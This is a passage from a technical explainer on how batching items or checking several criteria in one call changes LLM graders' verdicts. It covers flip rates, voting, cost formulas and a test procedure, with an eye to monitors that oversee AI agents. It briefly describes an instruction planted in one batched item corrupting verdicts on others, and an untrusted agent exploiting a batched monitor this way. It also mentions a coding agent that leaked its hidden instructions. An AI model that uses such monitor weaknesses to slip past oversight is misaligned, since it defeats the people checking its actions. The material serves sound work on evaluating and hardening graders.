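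Star ratings were the easiest task, with the models' ratings separating good reviews from bad ones at an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks. Putting reviews in new batches changed the predicted rating for 16% to 21% of them, but mostly between neighboring ratings that were both good or both bad, such as four stars and five. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar set a minimum excess over noise that would count as evidence of a general effect. All five smaller models reached it on short answers but none did on star ratings, so the authors claim the effect only for judgments with real ambiguity.

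Smaller batches change only somewhat fewer verdicts than larger ones. With five items per call, 9% to 16% of decisions on harm and short answers differed from those made when the same items were graded alone, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty items per call.

Batching only the items that the grader is sure about is not safe either. Xie and Alanwar called an item sure if the grader, seeing it alone, gave a "yes" decision a probability of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Between two random divisions into batches, the verdict flipped for 6% to 21% of sure items, as it did for the answer about the range of tolerance, and for 14% to 38% of unsure items. Grading the unsure items individually would therefore remove some of the changes but leave many.

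The larger models were steadier in the Gemma and GLM families, but Qwen3-32B was about as unstable on harm as Qwen3-8B. A model that was robust to trivial changes could still be sensitive to batching. In an earlier test on 2,000 comments, renaming the label of a single item changed 3.2% of Qwen3-4B's decisions and 1.1% of Qwen3-8B's, while batching changed about 13% for both.

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) found changes of a similar size with a larger model and a different task. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini read the titles and abstracts of 6,642 studies and decided which belonged in five software-engineering reviews. Switching from one study per call to batches of 20 changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the review.

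Hida and colleagues did not repeat the calls to measure noise, but another of their tests gives a rough idea of it. Adding a sentence about the expected share of relevant studies to the batched prompts changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, so noise probably explains little of its result. The same sentence changed 0.9% to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, so much of its apparent batching effect may be noise.

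None of these studies covers the strongest current models. The trend within two model families suggests these models may be steadier, but nobody has shown that the effect disappears.

### Order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if its verdict on an item depends only on that item. That is, Yᵢ(c) = Yᵢ(c′) for every item i and any two contexts c and c′, where Yᵢ is the verdict on item i. An item's context consists of its slot in the batch, the membership (which other items are there), and the order of those other items. A language model is not guaranteed to be separable, because when it writes the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has already read all 25 items and written eleven verdicts.

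To find out which part of the context matters, Xie and Alanwar changed the parts in different combinations. Suppose answer X first appears in the batch A, B, X, C, D. The last column shows the average share of decisions that changed in the actual experiment, across the five smaller models on harm and short answers:

| New batch | What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| D, A, X, C, B | Order | 10.8% |
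| C, X, D, B, A | Order and slot | 13.6% |
| E, F, X, G, H | Order and membership | 13.1% |
| G, E, H, F, X | All three | 14.8% |

Reordering an item's neighbors, without replacing them or moving the item itself, is enough to produce most of the flips. Each further change mostly affects the same borderline items, so the effects are not additive.

Verdicts are most stable in the first slot. When an item stayed there and its neighbors changed places, 4.0% of decisions changed, compared with 10% to 12% in the other slots tested. The model writes that slot's verdict before any other, so no earlier verdict can influence it.

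Membership adds only 1.2 points in the table, the difference between 13.6% and 14.8%. Xie and Alanwar first tested its effect with a measure they had chosen in advance, but that measure gave too much weight to the first slot, and they describe the corrected result as borderline. They then graded every batch in two of the divisions in nine different orders, which gave a more precise estimate. Membership accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation that the context caused in the underlying scores, and its effect was distinguishable from zero for all five models on both tasks. The effect matters more than its size suggests because reordering a batch doesn't change its membership.

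### Why small shifts flip many decisions

The link between scores and decisions follows from a simple model. Suppose the grader gives each item a hidden score and passes every item above a threshold. The scores follow a normal distribution, and D is the share of their variance that comes from the context instead of the item. With the threshold at the median, so that half of the items pass, the expected flip rate between two random contexts is

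F = arccos(1 − D)/π.

If the context adds 1% of the variance, it flips 4.5% of decisions. If it adds 10%, it flips 14.4%. For small D, the flip rate is approximately √(2D)/π, so it grows with the square root of D. To halve the flips, a builder therefore has to remove about three quarters of the variance that the context adds.

Fewer decisions flip when the threshold is far from the median, because fewer items lie near the threshold. If only the top 10% of items pass and D is 10%, about 6% of decisions flip. Half of those flips are passes that become failures, so about three in ten of the items that pass in one batch fail in the other. A monitor that flags rare events could therefore have a low overall flip rate but very unstable flags.

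In the experiments, D was between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and short answers and between 0.005 and 0.008 on star ratings. At the median, the formula gives flip rates of 11% to 23% on harm and short answers and 3% to 4% on star ratings, close to the measured rates.

Accuracy can miss all of this because a grader can make its errors on different items in each format, as the first section explained. The flip rate is e_A + e_B − 2e_AB, where e_A and e_B are the error rates in the two formats and e_AB is the share of items the grader gets wrong in both. If the grader gets 30% of items wrong in each format and 22% of items wrong in both, its verdicts differ on 16% of items. A model that is 88% accurate on single tweets and 87% accurate in batches may have changed anywhere from 1% to 25% of its yes-or-no labels. The small accuracy losses that Pipal and colleagues found are therefore compatible with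 the flip rates that Xie and Alanwar found.

AUROC is no better at revealing flips, because it falls roughly in proportion to D, while the flip rate rises roughly with the square root of D. Under a similar model, suppose a grader would have an AUROC of 0.80 if the context had no influence. If the context supplies 10% of the variance among good items and among bad ones, AUROC drops to about 0.79, but about 12% of decisions flip when the threshold is midway between the two groups.

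In the experiments, batching changed the smaller models' AUROC on harm and short answers by between −0.033 and +0.010. It raised the larger models' AUROC on harm by 0.011 to 0.057, partly because these models gave many comments the same rating when rating them one at a time. A check against human labels would have favored batching for the larger models on harm, even though putting the comments in new batches changed 8% to 15% of their decisions.

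AUROC also doesn't reflect changes in how many items a grader flags. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when grading them one at a time and 31% when grading them in batches. In the earlier sample, batching lowered its flag rate for comments that target a race from 58% to 35%, but raised GLM-4-9B's from 49% to 55%. Batching could therefore make one model more lenient and another stricter on the same kind of comment.

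In one of Hida and colleagues' reviews, batching improved the overall score even though it made more decisions worse than better. The review had 2,048 candidate studies, of which 71 were relevant. Batching raised Llama's F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, from 0.37 to 0.46. From their counts, the batched grader found 29 relevant studies that it had missed before, lost 13 that it had found, and newly included 72 irrelevant ones, so 29 decisions got better and 85 got worse. A review team that would rather read extra abstracts than miss a study might still accept the trade, but it would want to know that batching lost 13 relevant studies.

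On the other four reviews, batching changed Llama's F2 by between −0.101 and +0.043. Batching made Llama include more studies in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth were relevant, but the share it included fell by 25 percentage points in the one review where about half were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward including a middling share of each batch, but one balanced review is weak evidence for that.

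### Neighbors' texts and earlier verdicts

An item's neighbors can influence its verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already given them. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by editing batches partway through grading. For each task, they chose 200 target items and placed each one in the middle and at the end of a batch. They stopped the model just before it wrote the target's verdict, changed part of what it had read or written, and measured the probabilities for that verdict.

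One edit kept the neighbors' texts but replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, which changed 7% to 23% of target decisions on harm and short answers. Another kept the verdicts and replaced the texts, which changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, much less than the sum of the separate effects, partly because mismatched texts and verdicts, which do not occur in a normal batch, made the model less certain. The neighbors' texts and verdicts both affect the target decision, but the experiment cannot assign a fixed share of the changes to each.

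The values of the earlier verdicts affect the target decision. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level changed 8% to 54% of target decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the same neighbors had received when graded alone changed only 2% to 12%. A model's earlier verdicts seem to work somewhat like graded examples, except that nobody has checked whether they are correct.

Items graded together would still affect one another's verdicts if the earlier verdicts were hidden. In another study, Xie and Alanwar tested JEV, the commercial model that returns probabilities, on two sets of Chinese comments. JEV answers for each item against a shared context, without writing a list of verdicts. Grading 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of its decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed 1.7% and 1.5%.

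The items' texts also create a security risk. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Yue and Yao (2025) in which an instruction planted in one item corrupted the answers to other items in the batch. A monitor that reviews several actions by an untrusted agent in one call may have the same weakness, since the agent can influence some of those items.

### What voting removes

One remedy is to grade the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict, as the earlier method BatchPrompt does. Xie and Alanwar did this for two random divisions and counted the verdicts that still differed between them. Of the original flips, 71% to 76% remained after three orders, 60% to 69% after five, and 52% to 60% after nine. For Qwen3-4B on harm, nine orders reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 6.9%.

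Voting across orders soon uses up the savings from batching. Each order takes 76 input tokens per answer, so five orders take 380 tokens and nine take 684, compared with 460 for grading the answer alone.

Flips decline slowly as more orders are used, partly because they fall roughly with the square root of the variance. Averaging the scores from nine orders would divide the variance due to order and slot by about nine, but the number of flips by only about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold.

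The other reason is that reordering a batch doesn't change its membership, meaning which items are in it. Suppose the context adds 10% of the variance and membership accounts for 17% of that, the average in the experiment. Unlimited reordering would leave only the 1.7% due to membership. By the same model, two batches would still disagree on about 6% of items at the median, down from 14.4%. For the models and tasks in the experiment, Xie and Alanwar estimate that this minimum disagreement is between 4.5% and 8.9% of items.

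Voting over different random batches also changes which items are graded together, but it does not reproduce the verdict an item gets alone. Verdicts from one batch differed from single-item verdicts on 10.9% to 19.8% of decisions. The majority verdict of fifteen batches still differed on 8.4% to 17.8%, and going from nine to fifteen batches made almost no difference. If an answer fails alone but passes in 70% of batches, adding more batches makes a majority vote to pass it more likely.

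Some of this disagreement is a general shift toward leniency or strictness, which a builder can correct by moving the threshold. This correction removed about half of the disagreement for Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harm. It removed less in most other cases, and after it the majority still differed from single-item grading on 7.9% to 13.5% of decisions.

### Single-item verdicts are not the truth

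When an item gets different verdicts in a batch and on its own, the single-item verdict may be the wrong one. Xie and Alanwar examined the items on which the majority verdict from fifteen batches differed from the single-item verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the human label matched the batch majority more often than the single-item verdict, and in one of those four it matched the majority on 83% of these items.

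Grading an item alone seems to produce a verdict that differs from the batch majority about as often as a random batch's verdict does. After adjusting the threshold, Xie and Alanwar found that the single-item verdict differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of decisions. The verdict from one random batch differed from the majority of thirteen others on 11.0%. Merely rewording the single-item prompt changed 3% to 8% of decisions.

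Grading one item per call keeps each verdict independent of the other items. Two students who write the same sentence in reply to the same question get the same verdict, apart from numerical noise, regardless of what other students submitted. A school can also rerun one disputed answer without reconstructing the original batch. These advantages hold even if batching is slightly more accurate on average.

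Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per call and using stored prompts to recover most of the savings from grading items together. A builder who controls the model's software can also restrict the model's attention so that each item and its verdict draw only on the shared instructions and that item. The position codes and labels must also not depend on where the item appears in the call, or the verdict will still partly depend on it.

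### Tasks where other items help

Seeing the other items sometimes helps a grader. In a search system, for instance, comparing a passage with other candidates may make it easier to tell how well it answers a query. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro rate passages from 0 to 3, either one per call or in groups. They also averaged 15 ratings of each passage, reshuffling the groups or their order each time.

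These are GPT-4o's results on legal searches. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 would be a perfect separation of relevant and irrelevant passages:

| Passages per query | Passages per call | One rating each | Average of 15 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 32 | 41 |
| 30 | 10 | 31 | 46 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 90 | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| 90 | 30 | 20 | 36 |
| 90 | 90 | 14 | 29 |

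In this study, grouping passages did not improve results with one rating per passage, but it did after averaging several ratings. With 15 ratings per passage, shuffled groups gave the best result for all three models on all three datasets. Korikov and colleagues suggest that changing the surrounding passages makes the ratings more varied, so their errors cancel more than when the same single-passage prompt runs 15 times.

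This fits with the findings on voting. An average over many batches can move away from the single-item verdict and toward the human label. It can also require fairly few calls, since 15 calls with all 30 passages in each replace 450 calls with one passage each. But each passage still goes through the model 15 times, so averaging improves the ratings without reducing the compute needed for a single pass.

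The three models graded passages poorly in groups of 90, even though groups of that size fit easily within their input limits. Toward the end of such a group, the models almost stopped distinguishing relevant passages from irrelevant ones. All three models are now old, so the group size at which this happens has probably changed.

Joint scoring can also help train a grader. A process reward model is a grader that checks a solution step by step, and training one usually requires people to mark the first wrong step in many solutions. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained one without these labels. They placed about 13 math solutions in one prompt, marked a possible first error in each, and used Qwen2.5-14B's probabilities to measure how plausible the marks were as a set. They then trained a copy of the model to propose marks that scored well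 on this measure.

On four sets of math problems, the trained grader scored 8.5 to 13.3 F1 points higher at finding the first error than the original model did when judging one solution at a time. The original model also lacked the extra training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of joint scoring from that of the training, although Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring.

Earlier verdicts in the prompt also distorted the method's joint score. The score could become very high when every solution had the same mark, for example when all 13 were marked error-free, whatever the solutions contained. This happens because the model is more likely to predict a verdict that already appears several times in the prompt. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the marks fall into such patterns.

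The finished grader scores each solution separately, so its verdicts do not depend on which other solutions need grading. Developers can apply this approach more generally by letting a model compare items during training and then having it grade items one at a time.

### Batches that need long replies

Batching may be much harder for a grader that has to write more about each item than the word or digit needed to label a tweet. In *BatchGEMBA* (Larionov and Eger, 2025), graders list each error in a translation with its type and severity, and a program turns the list into a score. The prompt includes long instructions and three worked examples, so sharing it between items could save many tokens.

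When GPT-4o graded English-to-German translations one per call, its scores had a correlation of 0.613 with human scores. The correlation fell to 0.340 with two per call and was close to zero with 16. Grading two per call instead of one reduced token use by only about a quarter, from 5.4 million to 4.1 million on average across the language pairs. GPT-4o-mini and three smaller open models also did worse in batches.

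The decline was not steady. GPT-4o did better with four translations per call than with two, which suggests that chance or formatting problems affected some of the figures. When a small model first removed less important words from the translations, GPT-4o grading four at a time kept over 90% of the correlation it had when grading one at a time. Larionov and Eger did not expect shortening the text to help, and the result needs repeating with newer models before anyone relies on it.

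A batch size that works for short labels may fail for detailed feedback. Claude Haiku 4.5 could label 1,000 tweets per call with almost no loss of accuracy, while GPT-4o's correlation with human scores fell by nearly half when it analyzed two translations per call instead of one. Both the models and the tasks differ, so these results do not show how much of the gap comes from the longer replies.

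## Checking several criteria in one call

A batch can also consist of several criteria for a single item. Every item is checked against the same criteria, so its verdict doesn't depend on which other items are being graded, as it can in a batch of unrelated items. But a grader may still judge a criterion differently when it judges nine others in the same reply than when it judges that criterion alone.

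A builder can have the grader check several criteria in three ways. With separate calls, the grader is given one criterion at a time and returns a verdict on it. With a joint call, it is given the whole checklist and returns a verdict on each criterion. With a single rubric, it is given the whole standard and returns one overall score.

Separate calls send the evidence again for every criterion. If the instructions take S tokens, the evidence takes E and each criterion takes c, then checking K criteria takes K(S + E + c) input tokens in separate calls and S + E + Kc in a joint call. With five criteria and a trajectory of 49,400 tokens, the evidence alone takes 247,000 tokens in separate calls and 49,400 in a joint call.

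Prompt caching can avoid much of the extra cost of separate calls, but only if the evidence comes before the criterion, because a provider can reuse a prompt only up to the point where it first differs from an earlier one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent graders on 1,021 fairly short items, checking the criteria both separately and jointly. Their prompts put the criterion first, so nearly every separate call to GPT-5.6 Luna was billed at full price for the text under review. Even so, checking criteria separately cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as checking them jointly, though it took 4.9 times as many requests. Most of the cost was output, and the graders wrote an explanation for every criterion in both formats. With long trajectories, input would make up most of the cost, and the order of the prompt would matter much more.

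### Research reports and coding trajectories

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 2,458 yes-or-no checks with human labels. About two thirds concern research reports written by AI systems, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern the trajectories of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. One criterion was that an agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. When a user asked the agent to paste a secret key, it refused but revealed a hidden instruction while explaining why. The grader wrongly passed the response because the refusal itself was right.

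The score is balanced accuracy, calculated for each of four categories of criteria and then averaged. With one criterion per call, the best graders scored 94.7 on reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 89.4 on coding (GPT-5.4). Peng and colleagues then put several criteria for the same report or trajectory into one call, using six graders and a fifth of the checks. These are the changes in score for five of the graders, in points:

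| Grader | Reports: 2 criteria | 3 | 4 | Coding: 2 criteria | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −9.5 | +6.6 | −15.4 | −21.7 |

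Qwen3.5-27B, the sixth grader, did slightly better on reports when it checked several criteria in one call. On coding, all six graders lost points once a call included four or five criteria.

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the way evidence is scattered across a coding trajectory's tool calls, edits, failed attempts and repairs. In a joint call, the grader has to make several decisions from this long record, whereas in a separate call it has to search the same record for evidence on only one criterion.

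The size of the coding losses is less certain than their direction. Only 17% of the coding checks in the full benchmark are labeled "not satisfied". If the same holds for the sample, it contains about 29 such checks, and about three of them concern planning, the smallest category. Changing the verdict on one of those three would move the overall score by about four points. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria and lost 15.4 with four.

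Formatting failures may also account for part of the loss. When software could not read a reply, the researchers assigned random verdicts, which pull the score toward 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 81.3 on the full set of coding checks with separate calls, so a loss of 31.6 points would leave it close to guessing. That is surprisingly poor for a model that judges the same criteria well one at a time. A builder who sees a drop like this should count the unreadable replies before attributing the drop to poor judging.

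### Shorter texts

Results on shorter texts are mixed. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested whether graders could tell if a chatbot's reply met each requirement in its instructions. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% if it checked the requirements in separate calls and 70.4% if it checked them together. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

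Pan and colleagues' test design favors separate calls. Four graders first checked each full checklist in a joint call, and the researchers discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The test therefore omits many criteria that joint checking handles well. For the easier part of the benchmark, the labels are also the verdicts those four graders all agreed on when they checked one criterion per call.

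Rao and Callison-Burch used existing human labels and did not select criteria in this way. They compared the two formats for three graders on nine sets of material, including chemistry answers, learner essays and medical chatbot replies. Of the 27 differences in accuracy, 16 were reliably smaller than five points and seven were too uncertain to classify. The other four were statistically significant. Joint calls raised accuracy on learner essays by about six points for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies.

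As with batches of items, many verdicts can change even when accuracy stays similar. Out of 1,021 items, Luna got more criteria right in the joint format on 236 and more right in the separate format on 214. Some of these changes are noise, because Luna samples its output and the two runs were eight days apart.

### Joint checking can make a grader lenient

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at the direction of the errors. Two small models answered medical and scientific questions, and two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, checked the answers against a list of criteria for each question, giving eight combinations of answering model, grader and subject. The labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, so the study measures agreement with stronger graders rather than with people.

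Joint checking lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. Repeated calls also agreed less often in seven of the eight. Qwen2.5-3B became more permissive in joint calls, passing more of the criteria that an answer met but also more that it did not meet. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met throughout the checklist, but the increase was much larger in the early and middle parts than near the end. A criterion's position can therefore affect its verdict, as can the order of options within a rubric. Shuffling the checklist would spread this leniency more evenly across criteria but would not remove it.

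### What joint checking did to training

Zhang and colleagues measured how useful the verdicts were by training models on them. For each question, the model in training wrote eight answers. The grader checked each one, and the answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. The training method, GRPO, reinforces answers that score above the average of the eight. Afterwards, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on four test sets.

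Models trained on joint verdicts scored higher in six of 16 comparisons, but the differences were small. On average, joint checking lowered the test score by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop was from 0.371 to 0.332, and the largest gain was 0.006. A ten-to-six split could easily arise by chance, and in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, each method scored higher in two comparisons.

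The small effect makes sense because GRPO compares scores within each group of eight answers. If a lenient grader adds the same amount to every score, the gaps between them stay the same and the leniency cancels out. Leniency does more harm when it makes all eight scores equal, because the group then gives the model nothing to learn from. On science questions, joint checking by Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of such groups from 4.7% to 25.3% for one model and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the share rose by at most 3.3 percentage points.

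These results are weak evidence about uses where the verdict itself matters. For example, a monitor that has to decide whether an agent broke a rule can't rely on leniency canceling out across eight attempts.

### A small shift on a ten-item checklist

A grader's leniency matters most when work has to meet every criterion. Suppose a checklist has ten criteria, and each piece of work has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. Then 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, of the work deserves to pass. If the grader never fails a met criterion but passes one in five unmet ones, it passes 92% of criteria and 0.92¹⁰, or 43.4%, of the work.

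| Unmet criteria that the grader passes | Verdicts on criteria that are correct | Average score out of ten | Work that passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| One in five | 98% | 9.2 | 43.4% |
| One in two | 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

In the second row, the grader is right on 98% of criteria, but about a fifth of the work it passes should have failed. This problem is hard to see in the average score, which rises by only 0.2 points.

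About nine tenths of the wrongly passed work in that row misses just one criterion. Work that misses five would pass only if the grader overlooked all five failures, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. In practice, poor work tends to fail several criteria together, so fewer pieces miss just one and leniency has less effect. But checking the criteria in one call can also make the grader's errors cluster, so that it wrongly passes several criteria at once. And work that misses only one criterion may miss the one that matters, such as a rule against deleting files without permission.

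If a grader's errors in joint calls are nearly all lenient, a pipeline could accept its fail verdicts and recheck only the work it passes. In the second row, that would take one joint call for every item plus ten separate calls for the 43.4% that pass, an average of 5.3 calls per item instead of ten. None of these studies tested this method, and it would not catch good work that the joint call wrongly failed.

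### When one overall score did better

In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend a single rubric as the default. They compared five grading methods on student essays, biology answers, logs of agents ordering DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. Two of the methods split the judgment into parts. One checks each item on an expert's list in a separate call and adds up the yes-or-no verdicts. In the other, a model rewrites the rubric as a set of weighted subcriteria.

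The measure is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better:

| Grader | Biology: single rubric | Biology: one call per item | Essays: single rubric | Essays: model-written subcriteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
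| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.129 | 0.167 |

The single rubric beat the model-written subcriteria for all five graders, both on essays and on replies to harmful requests. The report's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is the single rubric's gain over weaker baseline graders, not over the split methods.

The loss from subcriteria is weak evidence about separate calls, because that method also changed the standard. A model wrote the new criteria, and a program set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the result fitted those examples too closely. Also, an essay's overall quality may not be a weighted sum of its parts.

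The biology answers allow a fairer comparison, because both methods used the experts' own list of up to 22 items. Separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that checking criteria together harms a small grader more than a large one.

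Most of the apparent conflict with the other studies comes from differences in what they measure. Suppose an answer meets seven of ten criteria, and a grader wrongly passes one and wrongly fails another. The total is still seven, so the grader's error by RAND's measure is zero, although two of its ten verdicts are wrong. Even the lenient grader in the second row of the checklist example would be off by only 0.02 on average. A format can therefore give accurate totals and still be a poor way to find out which rule an agent broke, and a single rubric doesn't return that information.

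The DNA-ordering results are harder to reconcile with the coding results. The logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens, like the coding trajectories, but all five graders came closer to the experts' scores with the single rubric than with separate calls. GPT-4.1's average error was 0.038 with the single rubric and 0.086 with separate calls, or about 0.2 and 0.5 points on the six-point scale. The steps of an order may build on one another, so a grader that sees the whole scale can judge how far the agent got, while separate calls judge each step on its own. The test covered 70 runs of one kind of task, and RAND did not test joint calls that return a verdict on each step.

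Dev and colleagues suggest trying separate calls when the model is small or the list of criteria is long, and comparing them with the single rubric before adopting them. The single rubric is a sensible, cheap starting point for a pipeline that only ranks work or tracks an average. When one broken rule should block an action, the grader has to return a verdict on each criterion. In that case, separate calls are safer for long trajectories until a test on the pipeline's own material shows that joint calls catch the same violations.

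## Testing a cheaper format before an oversight pipeline relies on it

Published flip rates show which changes are risky, but they come from other people's graders, prompts and items. A builder can measure the effect in a particular pipeline by grading the same sample of its work in both formats:

1. Grade a random sample with the full evidence, one item per call. This is the reference format.
2. Grade the sample again after trivial changes, such as repeating the call, renaming the labels or rewording the instruction, to get the noise baseline.
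3. Change one feature of the format, such as the crop or the batch size, and grade the same items.
4. Count the flips in each direction, from pass to fail and from fail to pass.
5. Have people label items without seeing either verdict, and compare both formats with their labels.
6. Add matched pairs of items whose true outcomes differ, and count how many pairs each format gets right.
7. Test the complete format, with all the changes combined.

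Before step 3, it helps to write down what result would be acceptable, since a large loss is easier to excuse once the new format has cut the bill by 80%.

### A test on 1,000 items

Suppose a second run of the reference format changes 30 of 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, and the cheaper format changes 100. The standard error of a flip rate p (the share of verdicts that change) on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the cheaper format's 10% flip rate, that is about one percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. This flip rate is 7 points above the 3% that changes from rerunning alone, and the difference also has a standard error of about one point. Testing 250 items would double both standard errors, and testing 4,000 would halve them.

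Suppose 65 of the flips go from pass to fail and 35 from fail to pass. The pass rate then falls by 3 points, again with a standard error of about one. If both directions were equally likely, so uneven a split would occur less than once in 200 tests, so the cheaper format is probably stricter. (McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, makes this comparison.)

To compare the two formats' accuracy, people need to label only the 100 flipped items out of the 1,000. On the other 900, the two verdicts agree, so both are right or both are wrong. If people side with the reference format on 58 of the flipped items and with the cheaper one on 42, the cheaper format is 1.6 points less accurate. The standard error is one point, so that difference could still be due to chance.

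Each format's overall accuracy also depends on the other 900 items, where the formats give the same verdict. Checking a random 100 of those gives a rough estimate. If the shared verdict is right on 90 of them, it is right on about 810 of the 900. The reference format then gets about 58 + 810 = 868 of the 1,000 items right, or 87%, give or take 5 points.

The matched pairs are meant to catch a grader that is stable because it ignores the evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders with small edits, some of which changed the substance of a text and others only its tone. Human annotators decided which way each substantive edit should move the verdict. The researchers also found that a predictor that used only surface form could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A grader can therefore agree with human labels fairly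 often while relying little on the substance.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends measuring consistency and bias together, correcting agreement for chance, and using at least two sets of items with different kinds of labels.

The combined format needs its own test because the flip rates of the separate changes don't limit the combined flip rate. If cropping changes 4% of verdicts and batching changes 6%, each compared with the reference format, doing both could change more than 10%. A grader might read one small crop well but mix up 25 of them. Measuring each change against the previous step does give a limit. If the builder first crops the images and then batches the crops, the total flip rate is at most the sum of the rates at the two steps, because any verdict that differs between the start and the end must have changed at one of them.

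### What each format costs

Xie and Alanwar give cost formulas for batches and for stored prompts, which a provider reuses at a fraction c of the normal input price. As before, there are S shared tokens, L tokens per item and k items per batch. The last column uses S = 2,000, L = 200, k = 25 and c = 0.1:

| Format | Cost per item, in full-price input tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single items, no stored prompt | S + L | 2,200 |
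| Single items, stored prompt | cS + L | 400 |
| Batches at full price | S/k + L | 280 |
| Batches, stored prompt | cS/k + L | 208 |

In this example, full-price batches save 1,920 tokens per item. Storing the prompt saves 1,800, and every item is still graded alone. When the shared text is long, storing it therefore removes most of the financial reason to batch. Grading single items with a stored prompt becomes cheaper than full-price batches once c is below 1/k, which is 0.04 for batches of 25.

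Some current prices are already below that. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide lists c as 0.1 for most Claude models, 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1. At these prices, a single item in the example costs 400, 300 or 250 tokens. For OpenAI, c is 0.1 on most models from GPT-5.6 onward and 0.05 on four newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies charge 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for the shortest period (five minutes at Anthropic, 30 at OpenAI), but this adds little per item when spread over thousands of items.

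The minimum length matters more. OpenAI doesn't store anything shorter than 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and Anthropic's minimum ranges from 512 tokens on its newest models to 4,096 on some older ones. Below the minimum, Anthropic charges full price without returning an error. The 400 tokens of instructions in the first section's example are too short for either company, so both would still charge full price for 460 tokens per answer.

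A builder can avoid this by lengthening the prompt. If useful instructions or examples bring the shared text to 1,024 tokens, each reuse is billed as about 102 tokens instead of 400. OpenAI calculates that for ten requests at c = 0.1, extending any prompt of at least 221 tokens saves money, and with many more requests the break-even point falls towards 102. OpenAI also advises checking that evaluations stay stable, which is sensible because graded examples added to reach the minimum length can shift the verdicts.

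Storing a prompt can also require reordering it, because the shared text has to come before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request for verdicts after the items. Moving that request changes the presentation, and a builder should test it like any other presentation change. On Claude models, a stored prompt becomes available only after the first response has started, so a pipeline that sends 1,000 calls at once gets little or no discount.

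The formulas leave out the grader's replies, which can cost more than the input when the grader explains its verdicts. Testing short items is still cheap. At 2,200 tokens per item and $4 per million tokens, one run of 1,000 items costs $8.80 in input. The same run on the 50-screenshot trajectories from the first section costs $540, and a test needs at least three runs.

### Averages, rewards and alarms

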